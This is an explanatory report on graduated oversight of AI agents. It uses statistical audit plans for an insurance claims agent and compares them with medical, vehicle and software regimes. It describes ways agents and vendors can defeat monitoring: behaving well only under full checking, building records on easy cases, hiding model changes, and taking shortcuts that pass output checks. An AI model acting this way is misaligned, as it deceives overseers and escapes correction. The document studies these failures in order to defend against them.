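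The levels follow Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 multi-level plan, as Hryniewicz describes it. In the earlier mix of windscreen claims (0.5% wrong) and disputed injury claims (10% wrong), the agent would do about four-fifths of its windscreen work at the floor, and specialists would check 17% of windscreen claims overall. They would check almost every injury claim, because the chance of 100 apparently clean injury claims in a row is less than one in 10,000.

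Checks and escaped errors would together cost about $4,950 a week. An insurer that already knew both error rates could keep windscreen claims at the floor and review every injury claim for about $4,500, so having to learn the rates adds about $450 a week. Checking every claim would cost more than twice as much. If the error rate on windscreen claims rose to 3%, the regime would adjust until specialists were checking 86% of them, without any manager having to notice the change.

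The planted errors are there to prevent careless checking from lowering the amount of checking required. Suppose the windscreen error rate is 3% and the specialists' catch rate falls from 90% to 30%. Without the planted-error condition, the share of claims they check would fall from 86% to 30%, and four times as many errors would go undetected.

### Separate records and enough evidence

If the insurer pooled both kinds of claim into one record and kept the same three levels, specialists would check 45% of all claims. They would open too many windscreen files and too few injury files, and the weekly cost would rise to about $8,800. ISO likewise requires users to apply the standard separately to each producer and each production process. Claims with similar causes of error can reasonably share a record, because an insurer that divides its work into 50 categories may never get 100 checks in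 some of them.

The regime counts checks instead of months because the same period can provide very different amounts of evidence. In three months, the insurer receives about 11,700 windscreen claims but only 130 house fire claims. If staff audit one in ten house fire claims, they check 13 decisions, and an agent that gets 10% of them wrong has a 25% chance of a clean record. A rule that promoted the agent after "three months without an incident" would give a clean record on house fires the same weight as one on windscreens.

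Some errors take time to appear, though. A claimant may not complain for weeks, and a fraud may be discovered only when the same person claims again. The insurer can allow for this by requiring a minimum period as well as the clean checks.

### How quickly to tighten

In the regime, relaxing oversight by one level takes 100 clean checks, but tightening it takes one error. An error justifies the faster response because it is much stronger evidence than a clean check. Suppose the agent's error rate on windscreen claims is either 0.5% or 5%. A specialist is ten times as likely to find an error if the rate is 5%, whereas a clean check is only about 1.05 times as likely if the rate is 0.5%. It therefore takes about 50 clean checks to balance one error.

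The statistician Bourke turned this reasoning into a running-score rule, which Hryniewicz also describes. The rule compares the number of checks between errors with a benchmark, which is about 56 for these two error rates. A gap of 30 checks adds 26 points to a warning score and a gap of 100 subtracts 44, though the score never goes below zero. Inspectors return to full checking when the score passes a limit. In Bourke's examples, this rule led to far fewer returns to full checking than Dodge's plan with the same ceiling on escaped errors. It is harder to explain to staff but probably the better choice if software keeps the score.

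Stricter versions of the multi-level plan return to full checking after every error, which would cost more than going up one level. For windscreen claims, this would add about 37 checks a week, at a net weekly cost of about $280. The insurer would respond faster if the agent's error rate suddenly rose to 5%. Each time that happened, going up one level at a time would let about two more errors escape, at a net cost of about $560. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if such rises happen more often than about once every two weeks, in which case the insurer should probably replace the agent anyway.

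Tightening oversight also requires enough reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues discuss *span of control*, the number of agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If several kinds of claim return to full checking in the same week, the specialists may fall behind, in which case the insurer should slow the agent down.

### Weighting errors by severity

ISO 2859-1 lets users sort errors into classes by seriousness, with a stricter quality limit for the most serious class. The insurer could count a payment to the wrong person as serious and a misspelled street name as minor. It should define the classes before it sees the errors, because a manager who wants to keep the checks relaxed has a reason to call every error minor. The class should also reflect what the mistake could have cost. A forged invoice for $80 causes a small loss, but an agent that accepts it might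 also have accepted one for $80,000.

Belyaev's 1975 plan makes weighting fairly simple. An error during full checking only restarts the count under Dodge's plan, but under Belyaev's it adds i to the number of clean checks the agent still needs. With i = 50, for example, an agent that makes its first error on claim 31 still needs 69 clean checks, compared with 50 under Dodge's plan. According to Hryniewicz, an agent that makes one or more errors per i claims will, in the long run, remain under full checking for good.

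If the insurer sets i equal to L/c, the loss from one error divided by the cost of one check, this condition becomes the threshold rule. L/c is 50 for specialists, so an agent ends up permanently under full checking if specialists find errors in at least 2% of its claims. A $5,000 error would add 500 clean checks to the debt, and a $50 error would add five. An agent with a 5% error rate still has about a one in seven chance of clearing its debt at least once, through luck at the start.

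### The audit floor

Multi-level plans need a minimum rate of checking because otherwise the rate can keep falling. Suppose each level cut the checks to a third of the previous level's. An agent would eventually go almost unchecked if specialists found errors in less than about 1.1% of its claims. After six cuts, they would check one claim in 729. If the agent then got worse, about 800 errors, costing about $400,000, would get through on average before specialists caught the first.

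The insurer can use the same calculation to set its floor. If it can tolerate N escaped errors before it notices a problem, the audit rate must be at least 1/((N + 1) × d). For nine errors, that is 11% with specialists and 20% with generalists. The same rates deterred a strategic agent in the earlier example, because it also required a 10% chance of catching each error. If a single error costs $50,000, nine escaped errors would cost $450,000, so the floor for house fires should be 100%.

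### After a model update

A new model version is arguably a new production process, and only part of the old record carries over to it. The simplest rule is to return to full checking after every model change. For windscreen claims this would be cheap, at around $400 a week with monthly updates. A good agent could get back to the floor within about 400 claims, or two to three days, with about 160 more checks than usual. But for a kind of claim that arrives ten times a week, 100 clean checks take ten weeks, so an agent updated monthly would never leave full checking.

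A smaller change could justify a smaller reset. If the vendor has only fixed a spelling mistake in the agent's letters, moving up one level is probably enough. The insurer can also run the new version on a few hundred old claims that specialists have already checked. This costs little and would reveal a serious decline before the new version decides any new claims. The test is weaker if the vendor trained the model on those old claims.

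The contract should require the vendor to announce every update. Otherwise the insurer will learn about a bad update only from its audits.

### Who may change the rule

Under ISO 2859-1, tightening is automatic, but relaxing is at the discretion of a "responsible authority". This can be the producer, the consumer, an independent body, or a combination that the parties agree in writing. Under the standard, the producer and consumer may be two departments of the same company.

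The same asymmetry suits AI oversight. Software can tighten the checks as soon as an error appears. A person should decide whether to relax them, because the count of clean checks can't reflect everything the insurer knows, such as a new kind of fraud that has appeared at a competitor. That person shouldn't be the manager whose budget benefits from fewer checks, or anyone at the vendor, which has an even stronger interest in relaxing them. Neither the vendor nor the agent should be able to edit the record.

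Nobody should be able to lower the floor because of a good record, since the floor deters a strategic agent only if the insurer is committed to it. But the insurer may have good reasons to revise it, such as a change in the size of claims. The insurer could review the whole rule once a year and write down the reasons for any change before seeing how it would affect the agent's current level.

### How these rules fail

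A rule can also fail because the agent or its vendor influences which claims enter the record. Azevedo points out that if a system for allocating work may also choose which tasks to delegate, the best solution on paper can be to delegate only a few easy ones. An agent that refers hard claims to staff is doing what the insurer wants, as long as nobody uses its record on easy claims to justify giving it hard ones.

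| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent builds its record on easy claims | It refers more hard claims to staff while its error rate falls | Assign claims at random within each kind, and track referrals alongside errors |
| The agent or the claims drift | Random audits find errors at shorter and shorter intervals | Use a running score, and give old checks less weight |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Several similar errors appear within days | Return to full checking, reopen similar claims and enforce the notice clause |
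| The agent behaves well only under full checking | Errors cluster soon after each relaxation | Hide the current level from the agent, and withdraw it after repeated returns to full checking |
| Reviewers lose skill or attention | They catch fewer planted errors and agree with the agent more often | Stop relaxing the checks, retrain staff and have them decide some claims without the agent |
| Checks never tighten after the agent has earned its freedom | Staff record errors, but managers grant exceptions and the level stays the same | Make tightening automatic, and require a written reason for each exception |
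| Checks never relax | The agent has far more clean checks than the rule requires | Name the person who must decide, and set a deadline |
| Tightening overwhelms the reviewers | The queue grows and reviews get shorter | Slow the agent down or suspend it for some kinds of claim |

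## Graduated oversight in medicine, vehicles and software agents

Teaching hospitals were relaxing supervision in stages long before AI agents needed oversight. Regulators and technology companies now apply similar rules to machines, but they disagree about what counts as a good record and who should judge it.

### Trainee doctors

Many hospitals organise the supervision of trainees around *entrustable professional activities*, which the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005. Each activity is a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over, such as admitting a patient or performing a lumbar puncture. On the usual scale, trainees first observe, then act with a supervisor in the room, then with one available if needed, and then alone. At the highest level, they supervise others.

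A trainee's record is mainly what senior doctors have seen the trainee do, and they also judge that record, often as a committee. They decide how much supervision is needed separately for each activity, so a trainee who admits patients alone may still need a supervisor in the room for a lumbar puncture. They also consider whether the trainee knows when to ask for help, which a count of past errors would not show. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is how well it chooses which cases to refer to staff.

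Supervisors usually use their judgement to decide when to tighten oversight, rather than sending a trainee back a level after a fixed number of mistakes. In the hospital trial, closer supervision did not significantly reduce errors. This is mildly reassuring evidence that supervisors don't step back too early, but the trial tested extra supervision, not the scale itself.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

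Utah is trying a similar progression with an AI system. In January 2026 the health technology company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there, under a state programme that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

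The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

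Axios' early report *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, stated that Doctronic was requiring physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. That is stricter than the signed agreement, which counts 250 patients in total, a number Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also gives. Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement required. The approved list has at least nine drug classes, so under the stricter rule physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

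A single count for all drugs combines easy renewals with risky ones. The list includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over the pilot's 191 drugs, physicians would review each drug only once or twice. The system approved 72% of requests in the first five months. At that rate, 250 patients making one request each would produce about 180 approvals. If none of these had a serious error, physicians could conclude only that such errors affect fewer than about 1.7% of approvals, by the rule of three. After 1,250 patients with no serious errors, the limit would be about 0.3%.

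The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, so reaching the required number of patients isn't enough to relax the checks. But the agreement doesn't define consistent safety. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't set a passing rate. It also has no rule for restarting the patient count when Doctronic changes the system.

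The state has just as much discretion to tighten oversight. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

In the final phase, how soon physicians find an error will depend heavily on the sampling rate. Suppose the system gets worse and physicians catch 90% of the errors in the renewals they open. If they open 10% of renewals, about ten bad renewals will go out, on average, before they find the first. If they open 5%, about 21 will. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but under the agreement, sampling starts only in the third.

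### What the Utah results show

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The published percentages for the first five months imply the following:

| Outcome | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| System approved, and the first physician agreed | 66% |
| System approved, and only the second physician agreed | 4% |
| System approved, and neither physician agreed | 2% |
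| System referred the patient, and the physician agreed | 19% |
| System referred the patient, and the physician thought it too cautious | 9% |

When the first physician didn't accept an approval, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the system's approvals. That figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned. Suppose 10% of the approvals were wrong and each physician independently noticed half of the wrong ones. Both would object to only 2.5% of approvals, so the reported figure would be 97.5%.

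The physicians also worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the state relaxes its checks. The independent evaluation should help, especially if its reviewers examine a random sample of the approvals the first physician accepted.

According to the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that some disagreements were ordinary differences of medical opinion, but it doesn't show that the system's mistakes were as harmless as the physicians'. Two reviewers may differ over whether to order a blood test, while an AI system may overlook a dangerous combination of drugs. The state therefore also looks at how serious the disagreements are. About three months into the pilot, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no reported cases above "minor-to-moderate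 risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought some referrals were too cautious. Tuning would make the existing record less relevant. Suppose the new version approved all the requests that the old one had referred too cautiously, but also a tenth of those it had referred correctly. If an approval counts as wrong when neither physician accepted it, the share of requests wrongly approved would rise from about 2% to 4%. The state would have good reason to restart the count of 250 patients.

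The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer to the claim that the first phase is dangerous, but it hardly applies to later phases. The American College of Physicians makes the more lasting objection that agreement between physicians and the system doesn't by itself show that the system is safe to use alone. It adds that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The system may miss this, and so may a reviewer who reads only what the system asked.

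By October 2026, Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Each will need its own track record, since Doctronic's results are little evidence of how another company's system will perform.

### California's permits for driverless cars

In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a company to have one permit to test autonomous cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. A separate state commission decided whether the company could charge passengers. Companies had to report collisions and, during testing, each time a car's autonomous mode failed or a driver had to take over for safety.

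Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved up these stages and then quickly back down. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, which it did. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV then suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, but let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver.

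The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason matters wherever the supervised company supplies the record, because withholding information casts doubt on everything the company has reported, while a crash is evidence against only one part of a car's performance. If the insurer learned that its vendor had hidden a failure, it would have reason to return every kind of claim to full checking, even those the failure didn't affect.

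The Cruise case also shows the value of having a level to fall back to, because the DMV could require human drivers again without banning the cars. Before it suspended the permits, it had cut the fleet, which reduced the number of people at risk while it investigated. The insurer could do the same by cutting the number of claims its agent decides each week.

### Autonomy that software agents earn

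For software agents, AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a rule with actual numbers. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the post is its own design for customers who run agents on its platform. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, and the score determines what the agent may do:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
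| T1: Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2: Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with unusual behaviour flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must hold a score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score falls below the bottom of its current tier. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from constantly switching between tiers.

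The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%), so good results on the other four measures can make up for poor accuracy. An agent needs a score of 96 to enter T4. If it scores 100 on everything else, it can get there with an accuracy score of 84 (75 + 0.25 × 84 = 96). With those other scores unchanged, it can then stay in T4 with an accuracy score of 64. If accuracy is the percentage of actions that are right, a T4 agent with perfect scores that began getting everything wrong would make 19 mistakes before its accuracy alone moved it down a tier.

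AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down regardless of its average. An insurer that adopted this design should also set a minimum for accuracy.

Promotion also depends on a short record, since a score that stays high for a full window reflects about 100 actions. Even 100 perfect actions are compatible with an error rate of 3%. Those actions may also be the wrong ones to count, because an agent in T1 can only read and list, and so earns permission to write without having written anything. Human approval of high-risk actions in T2 reduces the danger, but the agent is still promoted to harder work based on its record on easier work.

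The design is strong partly because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks anything the agent's tier doesn't allow and hides the blocked tools. Operators can also cut off all the agent's tools within seconds. When one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent on probation can't get around its limits by asking a trusted one for help.

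The design handles new versions and human reviewers less well. Each change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers a set of tests, and a single unauthorised action in a simulated attack blocks the release. These safety tests are strict, but AWS describes no return to T1 for a version that passes. The rate at which operators reject actions also limits the safety score, with a 30% rejection rate capping it at 70. If tired operators stop rejecting bad actions, the cap rises, and the agent may gain freedom because operators are reviewing it less carefully. AWS also gives agents test cases with known answers, but these measure the agent's performance, not the operators'. AWS reports no results from the design.

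An agent's score may not hold in a new setting either. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The system lost money at first but did much better in the company's offices once it had improved models and oversight tools. The same system then gave away a PlayStation, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it dealt with determined journalists rather than friendly colleagues.

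AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by risk and reversibility, regardless of the agent's record. The agent takes low-risk actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. The two AWS designs can be combined so that the agent's freedom in routine work depends on its record, while high-stakes actions always need approval. If no reviewer is available, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default.

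Coding agents mostly let the user decide how much oversight to apply. Kiro, for example, has a supervised mode in which the user reviews each change before it takes effect, and an autopilot mode in which the agent works alone. Claude Code also lets users switch from approving actions themselves to automatic approval. Users can change modes regardless of the agent's track record, so these settings are graduated oversight only if the user's organisation adds a rule about when to change them.

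*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes moving agents through four stages, from giving advice to working independently within set limits. Agents would advance based on demonstrated reliability, but the paper doesn't specify how much is enough. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates the framework but doesn't test it.

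### Company commitments and the law

In its published constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, Anthropic applies the same principle to Claude. It expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. In the meantime, it wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, because it believes people can't yet verify well enough whether a model's values and judgement deserve more trust. Anthropic sets no threshold for extending autonomy and makes the decision itself, so an insurer that uses Claude can't rely on the constitution to set its own audit rate.

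European law puts more weight on the situation and on the overseer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article allows good results to reduce oversight. Bad results can lead to suspension, because Article 26 requires an organisation to stop using a system if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

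These duties are not yet in force. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will still fall outside them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that decides windscreen or house fire claims.

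Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is doubtful for agents that plan and adapt as they work. Oversight rules based on a system's track record would partly address this, because they can tighten when performance changes. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on limits that organisations set in advance. It recommends restricting an agent's tools and permissions and requiring human approval for important steps, such as irreversible actions.

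The rules differ most clearly in whether they take account of past performance and of what the overseer knows:

| Rule | Does past performance change the checks? | Does the overseer need relevant expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Entrustable professional activities | Yes, for each activity | Yes, senior doctors |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Yes, after set numbers of patients | Yes, licensed physicians |
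| California's permits in 2023 | Yes, between permit stages | Partly, through training for safety drivers |
| AWS's score-based tiers | Yes, after each action | No |
| AWS's approval tiers | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, but without thresholds | No |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Only if a serious risk appears | Yes, competence and training |

Only the two medical rules clearly require both a track record and overseer expertise. The software rules include detailed measures of the agent but don't specify who approves its riskier actions. This gap matters because a weak reviewer can make the agent's record look better than it is. Under the AI Act, an insurer could appoint an excellent specialist and still have no rule for what that specialist's findings should change.

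### Can individual reviewers carry this weight?

All of these regimes depend at some point on a person noticing that something is wrong. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that organisations give this person an impossible job. Developers often provide a pause button or an approval prompt without the information people need to decide when to pause or whether to approve.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about half an hour to check that one answer. If the claims agent produced as much text for each decision, reading it all would take 500 hours a week.

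Checking only an agent's answer can be misleading. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining the averages. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

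This is a problem for any track record that counts correct outputs. The record would show a success, even though the same shortcut would fail on the next group if the chosen fly were unusually slow. Checking more outputs would eventually reveal the problem, but only after some had gone wrong. Examining the method in a few cases could reveal it sooner.

The instructions an agent receives also affect its record. The laboratory's researchers debated whether to give agents only a goal and the data or also the intermediate steps. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the shorter instructions. One researcher worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, giving the agent credit for people's reasoning. An insurer could make the same mistake by testing its agent with instructions from its best specialist and then letting busy staff write their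 own.

Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. This fits the evidence on complacency and directly challenges the idea of relaxing checks as an agent improves. When an error gets through, the reviewer may take the blame for a failure that developers and managers made likely. Researchers call a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

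Utah's agreement partly avoids this. The state promises not to discipline physicians who serve only as the named prescriber for the AI system's renewals, and it makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring the system. This protects the physicians from blame but also gives them one less reason to question the renewals issued under their names.

The evidence behind the criticism is stronger on how oversight fails than on how often it fails. The detailed cases come from one laboratory, where researchers were looking for faults in the agents and had time to investigate. They also show individual checking at its best, since experts did find the shortcut. One researcher could detect some errors quickly by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when it walks. If the lines didn't alternate, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the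 analysis. But the plot would still have looked plausible if a mistake had shifted every label by one video frame.

Passi and Singh would keep people in oversight and divide the work between the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers would let a reviewer click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. Organisations would give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and would secure access to the vendor's records before an incident. For high-stakes work, they would also decide what expertise a reviewer needs to judge the agent's methods.

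Graduated oversight can reduce the specialist time that this division of work requires. If specialists read the full records for a random 5% of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims, at half an hour each, they need 25 hours a week instead of 500. Payment caps and a gateway like AWS's can limit the damage from the claims nobody reads. But this works only if the specialists actually read the records they open, and better tools may not ensure that, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their new display.
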